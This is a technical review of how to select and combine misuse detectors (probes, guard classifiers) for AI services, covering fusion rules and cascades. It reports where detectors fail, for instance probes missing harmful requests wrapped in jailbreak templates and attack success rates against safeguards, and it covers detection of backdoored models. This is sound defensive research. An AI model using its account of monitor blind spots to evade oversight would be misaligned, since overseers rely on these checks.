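Anthropic has published the most relevant comparison of possible partners for a detector. The idea behind it appeared a year earlier, when Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested detectors that need little extra compute because they reuse the protected model's activations. They placed one of these in front of a detector that needs more compute, and only inputs that the first scored above a low threshold reached the second. At some settings this slightly outperformed the second detector alone, even though the system never averaged the two scores. They suggested, but did not test, that the two detectors' errors were uncorrelated, which would let the first remove more of the second's false alarms than of its correct flags.

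The follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), measured the correlation for three detectors:

- a linear probe that reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, the protected model
- a small classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5
- an extra-small classifier, fine-tuned from an internal model about a third of that size.

All three were trained on data from the same distribution. The test set had about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had never trained a classifier on exchanges from these testers. Cunningham and colleagues set every threshold, for single detectors and for pairs, to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. An attack succeeded if the system flagged nothing while the protected model was writing its reply, and a language model using a marking scheme scored the reply as containing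 enough harmful detail.

To combine two detectors, they took a weighted average of the logits,

z = αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂

and chose the α that gave each pair its lowest attack success rate.

On its own, the probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, which was better than the extra-small classifier and almost as good as the small one. The probe and the small classifier together had the lowest attack success rate, far below that of either alone, while the two external classifiers together were only modestly better than one. The probe and the small classifier also had a lower rank correlation than the two external classifiers. Equal weights were close to optimal for the probe and the small classifier, as the normal model predicts for two equally good detectors at any correlation.

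This is good evidence that a probe can be worth adding to a text classifier, even when both are trained on the same data. It is weaker evidence about why the probe helps, and three limits affect how much a service can conclude from it.

Cunningham and colleagues chose α on the same exchanges they used to report the result. Because α can be 0 or 1, a pair weighted this way can never look worse than its better member on those exchanges, so some of the modest gain from the two external classifiers may come from this choice of α. The probe pair benefits less, since it would have done nearly as well with equal weights.

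Second, they measured the correlation only on attack attempts, all about the same group of weapons. They did not measure it on benign inputs, where it matters more at a low FPR. Benign inputs are worth checking here because the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the external classifiers did. A threshold set on WildChat, where such requests are presumably rare, could produce many more false alarms for a service whose customers are chemists.

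Third, the comparison changes two things at once. The probe is less correlated with the small classifier than the extra-small classifier is, but it is also a better detector, and a better partner helps more even at the same correlation. For example, suppose the small classifier has an AUC of 0.97 and its correlation with either partner is 0.7. In the normal model, recall at an FPR of 0.1% is 33% for the small classifier alone, 36% with a partner whose AUC is 0.95, and 42% with a partner whose AUC is 0.97.

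Both differences probably contribute. A fairer test would pair the small classifier with a probe no better than the extra-small classifier. Such a probe would be easy to make, since Cunningham and colleagues found that probes reading fewer layers perform worse. If the weaker probe still added more than the extra-small classifier did, lower correlation would be a much more convincing explanation.

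### When two probes count as two detectors

Probes take so little compute that a service could run dozens. But they all read the same network and are often trained on the same data, so dozens might provide little more information than one.

Probes on neighbouring layers are mostly redundant. Liu, He and colleagues trained a probe on every layer of several open models and tested how each probe responded to different rewordings of a harmful prompt (*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*). Probes on neighbouring layers responded in much the same way, because each layer makes only a small change to the activations it receives. Probes on distant layers differed more, and on some models those on early layers detected certain rewordings that those on late layers mostly missed.

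One procedure for choosing layers first discards every layer whose probe has a low AUC. It then goes through the rest from best to worst, keeping a layer only if its responses are not too similar to those of any layer already kept. On one model with 28 layers, it kept layers 1, 3, 6, 8, 14 and 20. A final classifier takes the activations of all the chosen layers as input.

This is a reasonable way to avoid choosing near-identical probes, but it compares average responses to each kind of rewording, so it doesn't show whether two probes miss the same individual prompts. It also measures similarity only on harmful inputs. The harmful training examples were descriptions of sexual images and the benign ones were descriptions of scenes at home, so probes for weapons requests may not have the same pattern across layers.

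Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether using an early-layer probe and a middle-layer probe together works better than using one, and found no benefit. When they attacked a system with both probes, 75% of attempts succeeded, compared with 73% for the middle-layer probe alone. But neither probe blocked anything in the two-probe attack, so the result doesn't show how two working probes would combine.

They also measured performance on unmodified prompts, where the middle-layer probe separated harmful requests from benign ones with an AUC of 0.93 and the early-layer probe managed only 0.64. The early-layer probe was better at separating two collections of harmless text, with an AUC of 0.87. It had largely learned to recognise the kind of text rather than harm. A probe like this may well have a low correlation with good detectors on some test sets, yet be of no use when combined with them.

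If several layers are useful, it is usually simpler to train one probe on all of them. Cunningham and colleagues did this and got their best results when they used every layer together. Training one probe fits the weights for all the layers jointly, so the probe can account for the overlap between neighbouring layers instead of counting the same evidence many times.

Probes can also differ in which tokens they read. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) studied probes that read only the last token of the prompt and were trained on plain harmful and benign prompts. On each of three open models, they caught about 95% of plain harmful requests, but 72%, 87% and 64% of the same requests inside jailbreak templates. Much larger probes did about as well on two of the models and worse on the third.

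Doda could locate the original request inside the template for 279 of the missed prompts, and the same probe gave a high score there in every case. But flagging an input whenever any token scored high would be useless, because the highest token score was also above the threshold on every prompt in XSTest, a set of benign prompts that resemble harmful ones.

A second detector, which models how the activations change over the whole request, did much better with the same training data. On Llama-3.1-8B, it caught 98% of the jailbreaks and flagged 9.5% of XSTest, while the last-token probe caught 72% and flagged 23%. The published rates imply the following counts for 900 jailbreak prompts on each model.

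| Protected model | Missed by the last-token probe | Missed by the whole-request detector | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 250 | 17 | 14 |
| Mistral-7B | 118 | 27 | 12 |
| OLMo3-7B | 328 | 27 | 18 |

On Llama, the whole-request detector can replace the last-token probe, even though the correlation φ between their misses is only 0.17. It catches 236 jailbreaks that the probe misses, and the probe catches only 3 that the whole-request detector misses. Flagging a prompt when either detector fires would catch those 3 extra jailbreaks in 900, but would raise the false positive rate on XSTest from 9.5% to at least 23%. On the other two models, the probe adds 15 and 9 catches, again with far more false alarms. A combined score might use the probe more efficiently than this rule does, but the probe catches too few additional jailbreaks to help much.

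False alarms can coincide for a similar reason. He and colleagues found that probes designed to run while the model is writing tend to rely on a few high-scoring tokens, so technical terms in a harmless discussion of biology can trigger them. Two probes that rely on their highest-scoring tokens are therefore likely to raise the same false alarms, and a text classifier that reacts to vocabulary may raise them too. Adding harmless technical text to the training data had not solved the problem. He and colleagues instead averaged the scores of the eight most suspicious stretches of the conversation, so that one alarming phrase was not enough to trigger the probe, and penalised uneven scores on benign training examples. This method detected considerably more harmful exchanges at an FPR of 1%.

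They also found that the outputs of a model's attention or feed-forward components, the two main parts of each layer, give more accurate probes than the running total of activations that passes between layers. This is a reason to switch to those outputs, but it doesn't show that a service would gain from running both kinds of probe.

Two probes are worth counting as two detectors when the second catches harmful inputs that the first misses, at the same overall false positive rate. This is more likely when the probes differ in layer, position or training method, but only testing both on the same inputs can confirm it.

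### Selecting by added recall

For any kind of detector, a service should choose the candidate that most raises the recall of the whole set at the operating point. Neither AUC nor correlation is enough on its own, because AUC ignores overlap between detectors and correlation ignores their quality.

Suppose a service runs one guard model with an AUC of 0.97 and has room for only one more detector. In the normal model, with the best weights for each pair, the candidates compare as follows.

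| Candidate | AUC alone | Correlation with the guard model | Recall of the pair at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 33% |
| Second guard model | 0.98 | 0.9 | 43% |
| Probe | 0.93 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Random number generator | 0.50 | 0 | 33% |

The second guard model has the best AUC, but pairing it with the first gives a recall of 43%, no higher than the second would achieve alone. It therefore works better as a replacement for the first than as an addition to it. The probe is the best detector to add, although it is the weakest of the three real detectors.

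The random number generator has the lowest correlation with the guard model because their scores are independent in both classes. But its scores contain no information about harm, so its best weight is zero. If the service took low correlation as a sign of quality and weighted both scores equally, recall would fall from 33% to 11%. No real candidate is this bad, but low correlation is also misleading, to a lesser degree, for a detector that mostly responds to something other than harm, like the early-layer probe.

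To apply the rule to a longer list of candidates, a service can build the set one detector at a time.

1. Start with the detector that has the highest recall at the operating point.
2. Add each remaining candidate in turn, refit the combining rule, and reset the threshold so that the false positive rate stays the same.
3. Measure recall on inputs that played no part in the fitting, and keep the candidate with the largest gain.
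4. Repeat until the best gain is too small to justify the cost or to distinguish from chance.

Resetting the threshold in the second step matters because shared false alarms have different effects depending on how the service combines the detectors. They worsen an averaged score, as the normal model showed, but they lead to fewer refusals if the service refuses any input that at least one detector flags. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards separately, at least one led to a refusal for 60 of 100 benign prompts. If the refusals had been independent, the figure would have been 81. The assembled system refused 83, because two of the safeguards change how the model answers. Comparing recall at a fixed false positive rate accounts for the overlap under either rule.

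Recall should count only what the detector itself contributes. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes two guards that looked almost equally effective: 100 of 100 responses were refusals with the first guard running, and 91 of 100 were with the second. The first guard had produced 99 of its 100 refusals, but the protected model had produced all 91 of the refusals seen with the second. A service should therefore measure both added recall and joint misses on the harmful requests that its model would otherwise answer.

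The result also depends on the attacks in the test. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the guard model was the best safeguard against the main search, with breaches on 3% of attempts. Under a second kind of search, which tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts, its breach rate was 19%, and the best safeguard was the system prompt that encourages refusal, at 7%. It is safer to calculate the added recall separately for each kind of attack, and to be suspicious of a candidate whose whole gain comes from one of them.

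Adding detectors one at a time can miss two that are useful only together, though Bansal and Pepe's results suggest that searching for such pairs is unreliable without a lot of data.

Detecting a small difference in recall requires a large test set. Suppose two candidate sets of detectors disagree on 100 of 1,000 harmful inputs, and the first is right on 55 of them and the second on 45. The first set's recall is one percentage point higher, but a split this uneven would often occur by chance between two equally good sets. The service can then reasonably choose the cheaper detector, or the one that reads something the rest of the set does not.

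## Fitting the combining rule

A combining rule turns all the detectors' scores on a conversation into one number. The ideal number is the joint likelihood ratio, which a service can only approximate. Simple rules approximate it by making strong assumptions about how the detectors depend on each other, while flexible rules learn the dependence from labelled examples. Benign examples are plentiful, so the number of harmful ones usually determines which rules are practical.

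Few studies have compared these rules on misuse detectors. Most of the evidence comes from biometrics (such as face and fingerprint recognition) and from detectors of AI-generated images and sabotaged AI models. The same mathematics applies in these fields, but the size of a gain in one doesn't reliably predict the gain in misuse detection. The closest study used toxic comments and tweets.

### Taking the maximum

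The simplest rule ranks each input by its highest score:

score = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

It requires no labelled harmful examples, only scores on a common scale, and it suits specialised detectors. Suppose that misuse comes in several kinds, and that detector k responds only to kind k and scores every other kind as if it were benign. If the scores are also independent within each kind and among benign inputs, the joint likelihood ratio is

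L(s) = w₁L₁(s₁) + w₂L₂(s₂) + …

where wₖ is the share of misuse that belongs to kind k and Lₖ is detector k's likelihood ratio for that kind. The largest term usually dominates the sum, so ranking by the largest term comes close to the best ranking.

For example, two detectors might give input A ratios of 50 and 0.1, and input B ratios of 5 and 5. If each detector specialises in a different one of two equally common kinds of misuse, the joint ratios are about 25 for A and 5 for B, so A is more suspicious. If both detectors respond to all misuse and are conditionally independent, the ratios multiply to 5 for A and 25 for B, so B is more suspicious.

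The maximum rule fails when one detector often gives benign inputs high scores. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) combined five scores from three detectors of AI-generated images in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, and tested them on 2,000 pictures of faces, half of them synthetic. One detector wrongly flagged 396 of the 1,000 real photographs at a threshold of 0.5, so the maximum rule flagged them too. The rule classified 72% of the pictures correctly, compared with 95% for the best single score. Converting each score to a likelihood ratio before taking the maximum should prevent many of these errors, but requires labelled data.

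### Averaging logits with fixed weights

A weighted average uses every score:

z = α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + … + αₙzₙ

Here z₁ to zₙ are the detectors' logits, and the service chooses the weights without fitting them to harmful examples. Logits are usually better than probabilities because evidence adds on a logarithmic scale. For example, probabilities of 0.999 and 0.5 have a lower average than 0.8 and 0.8, but a higher average logit (3.5 compared with 1.4). However, an overconfident detector, such as a guard model that often outputs 0.99999, can dominate the average. A simple precaution is to rescale each detector's logits to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on benign traffic.

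Equal weights work well for detectors of similar quality with similar overlap, and they were close to optimal for the probe and the small classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They work badly when the set contains a poor detector. In the image study, one of the five scores had an AUC of 0.62, and the mean of all five had an AUC of 0.991, below the 0.996 of the best single score.

Equal weights also count near-copies too heavily, but a service can correct this using benign traffic alone. If the service assumes all the detectors are equally good, the normal model gives weights proportional to Σ₀⁻¹1, where Σ₀ is the detectors' correlation matrix on benign inputs and 1 is a vector of ones. Suppose two text classifiers have a correlation of 0.9 and a probe is independent of both. Each classifier then gets a weight of 0.53 and the probe gets a weight of 1. If each detector has an AUC of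 0.90 and the correlations are the same on benign and misuse inputs, recall at an FPR of 0.1% rises from 27% with equal weights to 31% with these weights.

### Calibrating each detector and adding

With some labelled harmful examples, a service can estimate how much evidence each detector's score provides.

1. For each detector, fit a line aₖsₖ + bₖ that predicts the log odds of harm from that detector's score alone. This is called Platt scaling.
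2. Subtract ln(n₁/n₀), where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and benign examples used in the fit. The result estimates the detector's log likelihood ratio.
3. Add the log ratios of all the detectors.

This is the independence rule with estimated terms, an established method in biometrics. *Quality-Based Conditional Processing in Multi-Biometrics* (2022) uses it to combine scores from different sensors. The stated advantages are that a log ratio has the same meaning for every system and that nobody has to compute a new threshold when part of the system changes. Poh (2006), in a thesis on the same subject, writes that log ratios are more useful in practice than probabilities because their distribution is easier to approximate.

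Each detector has two parameters to estimate, so a few dozen harmful examples can be enough. Different detectors can be fitted on different examples. If a detector crashes and gives no score, the service can leave out its term, provided crashes are equally common on harmful and benign inputs.

Calibrating the detectors separately doesn't prevent double counting, because the separate fits contain no information about overlap. Dependence also makes the total overconfident, so a fixed threshold is no longer reliable. A service that uses this rule with correlated detectors still has to measure its false positive rate after every change.

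### Logistic regression

Logistic regression fits all the weights together:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = w₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where p is the predicted probability that the input is harmful. The fitting procedure looks for the weights that make the labels of the training examples most probable. At those weights, every detector k satisfies

Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) sᵢₖ = 0

where yᵢ is 1 if example i is harmful and 0 if it is benign, and sᵢₖ is detector k's score on that example. This condition is how the method accounts for correlation. Suppose two detectors are near-copies and each starts with the weight it would have alone. When both scores are high, the predictions are too high, so the sum is negative for both detectors. The procedure then lowers both weights until the predictions match the labels. With an exact copy, the data determine only the total of the two weights, and any split of that total gives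 the same ranking.

If the log likelihood ratio is a weighted sum of the scores, logistic regression recovers the best ranking, given enough data. Normal scores with the same covariance in both classes meet this condition, and the fitted weights then approach the Σ⁻¹d of the normal model. According to *Cross-Sensor Periocular Biometrics in a Global Pandemic* (2019), a fused score with weights trained this way is a well-calibrated log likelihood ratio. The share of harmful examples in the training data affects only the constant w₀, which doesn't change the ranking, so a service can make that share far higher than it is in real traffic.

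For example, suppose detector A separates the classes by 2.5, detector B separates them by 1.5, and the two detectors have a correlation of 0.4 within each class. With unlimited data, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Weight of A | Weight of B | Combined separation | Recall at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 0 | 2.50 | 28% |
| Equal average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.39 | 24% |
| Calibrate and add | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.51 | 28% |
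| Logistic regression | 2.26 | 0.60 | 2.56 | 30% |

Averaging A and B with equal weights performs worse than using A alone. Calibrating both scores and adding them only matches A, because double counting the evidence they share cancels what B contributes. Logistic regression gives A almost four times B's weight and improves recall by two percentage points.

The rules also rank individual conversations differently. Suppose one conversation scores 3 on A and 0 on B, and another scores 2 on both. Their true likelihood ratios are 34 and 11, so the first should rank higher, as it does under logistic regression. The equal average gives them 1.5 and 2, and calibrating and adding implies ratios of 26 and 43, so both of these rules rank the second conversation higher. The 43 is too high because adding counts the detectors' shared evidence twice.

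Fitting the weights takes few harmful examples if the normal model holds. With n harmful examples, k detectors and plenty of benign data, errors in the estimated weights reduce the combined separation D by about (k − 1) / (2nD) on average. In the example above, fitting with 20 harmful examples would reduce D by only 0.01. With ten detectors and the same D, 20 examples would reduce it by 0.09, which lowers recall by about three points. Real scores fit the normal model less well, and harmful examples are often variations of one another, so it is safer to follow a common rule of thumb from medical statistics and use at least ten harmful examples per fitted weight.

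When detectors are near-copies of each other, their individual weights are unstable, and large weights with opposite signs can appear by chance. Penalizing large weights in the fit reduces this problem.

A more basic limitation of logistic regression is that it can only learn a weighted sum of its inputs. If the correlations differ between the classes, the service has to add squares and products of the scores as inputs. When the weighted sum is a poor approximation, the fit is a compromise over all the training examples and may be wrong at the strict thresholds that matter most.

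### Estimating the joint densities

A more direct approach is to estimate the distribution of the scores in each class and divide one density by the other. A kernel estimate places a small bump on every training example and averages the bumps. A mixture of normals uses a few broad components instead:

p̂(s) = π₁N(s; μ₁, Σ₁) + π₂N(s; μ₂, Σ₂) + …

Each component is a multivariate normal density with its own mean, covariance matrix and share π of the total. The covariance matrices capture dependence between the detectors, and enough components can approximate a density of almost any shape. The ratio of the two density estimates is the combined score, so the service doesn't have to choose weights or put the detectors on a common scale.

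*Likelihood Ratio Based Biometric Score Fusion* (Nandakumar et al., 2008) takes this approach with mixtures of normal distributions. It reports consistently high performance on three biometric databases compared with common methods that transform scores or train a classifier. This supports the general approach, but biometric systems can often generate many more labelled comparisons than a misuse team has confirmed attacks.

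The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of detectors. For five detectors, a mixture with three components has 62 parameters in each class, whereas logistic regression has six in total. A mixture probably needs several hundred harmful examples even for two or three detectors, and a kernel estimate probably needs more. If each of three detectors has ten score ranges, there are 1,000 combinations, so 500 harmful examples would leave at least half of them empty.

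The ratio is least reliable at the top of the ranking, where there are hardly any benign examples. The estimated benign density there is close to zero and depends mostly on the assumed shape of the tails, so a small change in that estimate can change the ratio by a large factor. Continuous densities also fit badly when a detector often outputs the same value. *An Integrated Soft Computing Approach to a Multi-biometric Security Model* (2018) notes this problem for biometric systems, and guard models that output only a label or a probability rounded to 1 would have it too. The usual remedy is to treat each such value as a separate category.

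Mixtures handle missing scores well. *Benchmarking Quality-Dependent and Cost-Sensitive Score-Level Multimodal Biometric Fusion Algorithms* (2021) explains that the distribution of the remaining scores follows from the fitted means and covariance matrices, so nobody has to refit the model when a detector is unavailable.

### Copulas

A copula is a function that describes how variables depend on each other, separately from the distribution of each one. By a result called Sklar's theorem, a continuous joint density always splits into these two parts:

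p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p₁(s₁) × … × pₙ(sₙ) × c(u₁, …, uₙ)

Here uₖ is the share of inputs in the class that score below sₖ on detector k, and c is the copula density. If the scores are independent, c is 1 everywhere. Applying the formula to both classes and taking the log of the ratio gives

ln L(s) = Σ ln Lₖ(sₖ) + ln c_harmful − ln c_benign

The sum is the independence rule, and the last two terms correct it for dependence. A service can therefore keep its calibrated detectors and estimate only the correction from inputs that all of them have scored. Estimating the correction with a Gaussian copula takes three steps.

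1. Within each class, replace every score by the share of that class with a lower score.
2. Convert each share to the point on a standard bell curve that has the same share below it.
3. Compute the correlations between the converted scores.

The correction then needs one correlation for each pair of detectors in each class. A hundred or more harmful examples should give a rough estimate. *Fusing Censored Dependent Data for Distributed Detection* (He and Varshney, 2015) notes that a copula is unchanged by any strictly increasing transformation of the scores, so it doesn't matter whether a detector outputs probabilities or logits. In the paper's simulations of sensor networks, copula-based fusion rules detected targets much better than rules that assumed independence.

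The main risk is choosing the wrong copula, because copulas with the same correlation can differ greatly in how often extreme scores occur together. Suppose two detectors have a correlation of 0.5 on benign inputs. With a Gaussian copula, about 5% of one detector's false alarms at an FPR of 0.1% are also false alarms for the other, and this share shrinks towards zero as the thresholds rise. With a Student-t copula with four degrees of freedom, the share levels off at about 25%. Zhang and colleagues warn that Gaussian copulas perform poorly on data with heavy tails, and that many alternatives use a single parameter to describe the dependence among all the variables.

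Zhang and colleagues instead use vine copulas, which build the joint distribution from a separate copula for each pair of variables. Some of these copulas are conditional on other variables. The approach is much more flexible, but five detectors require ten pair copulas in each class. They acknowledge that their method needs sufficient data.

Another model of dependence, from Trick and Rothkopf, applies to classifiers that output a probability for each class. It builds two classifiers' outputs from random quantities, some of which the classifiers share. A larger shared part means a higher correlation, and with no shared part the model treats the classifiers as independent. The model also learns each classifier's tendencies, including its biases, so the combination can improve on the individual classifiers even when they are highly correlated. However, it allows only positive correlations.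 Its density also has no closed form, so combining the scores on each new input requires repeated random sampling, which would be slow for a service with millions of conversations.

### Boosted trees

Boosted trees make no explicit assumption about dependence. The method adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the previous trees leave:

F(s) = η[T₁(s) + T₂(s) + … + T_M(s)]

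A tree applies a few tests, such as whether the probe's score is above 0.7, and outputs a number that depends on the results. The factor η, typically about 0.1, limits each tree's influence. Trees can make a high score from one detector count only when another detector's score is low, which a weighted sum can't do.

The flexibility of boosted trees isn't always useful. When Singh and colleagues fitted combining rules to their face pictures and tested them on held-out pictures, boosted trees had an AUC of 0.9985 and logistic regression had 0.9989. Both beat the best single score. With five scores and 2,000 labelled pictures, there was apparently little to learn beyond a weighted sum. In misuse detection, trees are probably worth trying only with a thousand or more harmful examples.

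Trees can also leave many inputs tied in the ranking, because each tree gives the same output to every input in a region of possible scores. Once a detector's score exceeds the highest split that the trees have learned for it, further increases have no effect. At an FPR of 0.1%, the top of the ranking may consist of a few large groups of tied inputs.

Missing scores can cause much worse errors. The version of the system that Singh and colleagues had deployed used boosted trees because they can send an input with a missing score down a default branch. But no training example had a missing score, so the default branches were arbitrary. For a single-pixel image, four of the five scores were missing and the fifth gave a probability of 0.019 that the image was synthetic. The trees output a probability of 0.9985. With all five scores missing, they would have output 0.9995.

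Singh and colleagues recommend handling such failures outside the fitted rule. Their system should give no verdict if fewer than two different kinds of detector respond, and otherwise it can average the remaining scores. Both rules would be easy to apply to misuse detection, where a guard model might time out on a very long conversation.

### Gating

With gating, the weights depend on the input, so a service could rely on a jailbreak detector for one conversation and a topic classifier for another. Wang, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *AID*, apply this idea to detectors of harmful text:

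s(x) = w₁(x)s₁(x) + … + w_K(x)s_K(x)

wₖ(x) = exp(−θₖ·h(x)) / Σⱼ exp(−θⱼ·h(x))

Here h(x) is an embedding of the text, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and θₖ is a list of learned coefficients for detector k. The weights sum to 1. Training adjusts the coefficients to move the average scores of harmful and benign text apart while keeping the spread of scores within each class small.

They trained eight detectors on Wikipedia comments and tweets with labels such as "toxic", "threat" and "hate", then fitted the gate to 2,000 labelled sentences. On 10,000 test sentences, AID's AUC was 0.07 to 0.21 higher than that of the best single detector, with a median gain of 0.12. On hateful tweets, AID's AUC was 0.90 and the best single detector's was 0.69. With 200 training sentences instead of 2,000, AID's AUC on a mixture of toxic and offensive text fell only from 0.92 to 0.89.

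These gains depended on weak detectors. The eight detectors were trained only on harmful text. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues replaced them with ordinary classifiers trained on both harmful and benign text, and the gain almost disappeared. AID matched the best classifier on most labels but was worse on hateful tweets (0.88 against 0.90) and offensive ones (0.91 against 0.95). A plain average did about as well as AID on nearly every task.

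Even the large gains may have little to do with combining detectors. Because the gate reads the text, it can act as a new classifier. If one detector always outputs 1 and another always outputs 0, neither carries any information about harm, but the gated score equals w₁(x), which can still classify harm well from the embedding. Their experiment on the mixture of toxic and offensive text fits this explanation. Two detectors with AUCs of 0.62 and 0.66 reached 0.88 when gated together, while averaging their scores gave only 0.64. The comparison methods didn't include a classifier trained directly on the same embeddings and labels, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the gate alone.

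The theoretical case for AID is also weaker than it appears, because the proof shows that a gated sum with ideal weights estimates a certain log ratio with the least squared error, not that it gives the best ranking. For K equally common kinds of misuse, the gated sum exceeds the true log likelihood ratio by between 0 and ln K, depending on the input. With eight kinds, it can overstate the likelihood ratio by up to a factor of eight on some inputs and not at all on others.

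A gate has hundreds of coefficients per detector, and it can learn to treat certain topics or styles as signs of harm because they were common in the training attacks. Wang and colleagues did not test the gate against adversarial attacks. For misuse detection, a service should therefore compare any gated rule with logistic regression on the same scores and with a new classifier trained on the same text.

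### How fitted rules do on new data

The largest test of fitted combinations comes from TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA. Teams built detectors for trojans, which are hidden backdoors that make an AI model misbehave when a trigger appears. These detectors examine whole models, so the task is quite different from misuse detection, but the problem of combining correlated scores is the same.

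*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports on two types of ensemble, with 5 to 20 detectors, in each of nine rounds. One used LASSO, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, and the other used support vector regression, a more complex method. The measure was cross-entropy loss, which rises sharply with confident errors, so lower is better.

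On the test models, an ensemble had the lowest loss in all nine rounds. But Reese and colleagues seem to have fitted the ensembles to those same models, so we learn little from this result. On a separate holdout set, an ensemble was best in five rounds, sometimes by a wide margin. In one round on models that recognise names in text, the better ensemble had a loss of 0.19 and the best single detector had 0.32. In the other four rounds, the single detector with the lowest loss on the test models beat both ensembles on the holdout set.

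The losses of the LASSO ensembles changed by an average of 51% between the two sets, and those of the more complex ensembles by 60%, compared with 14% for the best single detectors. Reese and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which the correlated detectors made worse. Many of the detectors were successive versions from the same team, and in every round at least one pair had a correlation above 0.95. These correlations cover clean and poisoned models together, so they overstate the dependence within each class. Cross-entropy penalises overconfidence, so the ensembles' rankings may have worsened less than their losses suggest.

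The first draft of the image study had a related problem. It concluded that a calibrated single detector beat the combination, but it had calibrated the detector on the new pictures and used a combination fitted elsewhere. Singh and colleagues had fitted their boosted trees to 67,231 images from another source. On the 2,000 face pictures, those trees had an AUC of 0.990, lower than the 0.996 of the best single score. After refitting on pictures of the same kind, the trees' AUC rose to 0.9985. This beat the best single score calibrated on the same pictures by a small margin, 0.0025, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

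The real and synthetic face pictures also had different JPEG compression settings, which weakens all the results on them because a program could have separated the two groups by those settings alone. The refitted rule may partly have learned which detectors respond to compression. A misuse team could make the same mistake by taking its harmful examples from hired testers and its benign ones from ordinary customers, since the combining rule could then learn to recognise the testers' style.

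### When a higher score lowers the rank

A fitted rule can rank an input lower because one detector scores it higher. Sometimes this is correct. For example, if a detector responds mostly to technical vocabulary, its high score is evidence that vocabulary, rather than misuse, may have raised another detector's score. More often, the lower ranking results from noise or from the shape of the fitted model.

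Suppose a team fits a separate normal distribution to one detector's scores in each class. Benign scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and harmful scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The estimated likelihood ratio is about 180 at a score of 3 and 800 at a score of 4, but only 2 at a score of 6. The narrower harmful curve drops faster than the benign one, so the model treats very high scores as probably benign, even if the training data contain no such scores.

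Noise has the same effect in rules that estimate a ratio for each range of scores. The following counts come from an invented sample of 200 harmful and 10,000 benign inputs.

| Score range | Harmful inputs | Benign inputs | Estimated ratio | Ratio after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 20 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 24.5 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 24 | 60 | 20 | 24.5 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 60 | 20 | 150 | 150 |

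The ratio falls from 30 to 20 between the two middle ranges, probably by chance. Smoothing with wider ranges or broader kernels reduces such reversals because each estimate uses more examples. *Robust Biometric Score Fusion by Naive Likelihood Ratio via Receiver Operating Characteristics* (Tao and Veldhuis, 2013) estimates each system's likelihood ratios from a limited number of points on its ROC curve, which has a similar effect.

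Isotonic regression ensures that the ratio never falls as the score rises. It merges neighbouring ranges that are in the wrong order until none are, as in the last column. On the ROC curve, each merger replaces a dent with a straight line. Merged ranges are tied, which is probably why isotonic calibration lowered the best single score's AUC from 0.9961 to 0.9946 in the image study. A service can use the original score to break the ties.

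With several detectors, the equivalent is to constrain the whole rule. In logistic regression, the team requires every weight to be zero or more. In boosted trees, it rejects any split that would give a lower output for a higher score, which common software packages support. The constraint reduces overfitting and makes the ranking easier to explain to reviewers. It also rules out the useful negative weights described above, but those depend on correlations that can change, so the constraint is a sensible default for most services.

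### Choosing a rule

The number of labelled harmful examples is a rough guide to the choice. The boundaries in this table are approximate and refer to distinct attacks, since 500 rewordings of ten prompts are worth closer to ten examples than to 500.

| Harmful examples | Rule to start with | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | Average of rescaled logits, with less weight on detectors that overlap on benign traffic; the maximum if each detector has its own speciality | One poor detector spoils the ranking |
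| About 20 to 100 | Logistic regression on two to five scores, with a penalty and no negative weights; calibrating and adding if no examples have scores from every detector | Unstable weights, or double counting if the detectors are only calibrated separately |
| About 100 to 1,000 | Logistic regression, with squares and products if the correlations differ between classes; a Gaussian copula as an alternative | Wrong shape at extreme scores |
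| Over 1,000 | Boosted trees with a monotonicity constraint, or mixtures of normals for a few detectors | Overfitting to old attacks, and ties at the top |
| Several thousand, of many kinds | Gating | The gate learns topics or styles instead of harm |

A service with enough data for a more flexible rule should still fit logistic regression as a baseline. It should switch to the flexible rule only if that rule has higher recall at the operating point on kinds of attack that were absent from both rules' training data.

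## Running detectors in sequence

The combining rules above need every detector's score on every conversation, which often takes more compute than a service can spare. A cascade avoids most of that computation by running a low-compute detector on all traffic and a higher-compute one only on the inputs that the first scores as suspicious. Kramár and colleagues trace the design to an object detector that Viola and Jones built in 2001, in which a low-compute layer quickly rejected most of the negative examples. The second detector can't correct the first one's misses, because it never runs on them.

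### What a cascade saves

Most of the cost of a language-model detector comes from the tokens it reads and writes. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) prices a monitor roughly as

cost = read price × tokens read + write price × samples × tokens written

where "samples" is the number of times the monitor judges the same text so that its scores can be averaged. Prices per token differ by about a factor of ten between small and large models. Having the monitor reason step by step multiplies the tokens it writes by another 10 to 100. Rereading is expensive too. In a conversation of 100 equally long messages, a monitor that rereads everything after each message reads about 50 times as many tokens as one that reads the conversation once at the end.

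If the first detector costs c₁ per input, the second costs c₂, and the first escalates a share e of the traffic, then

cost per input = c₁ + e × c₂

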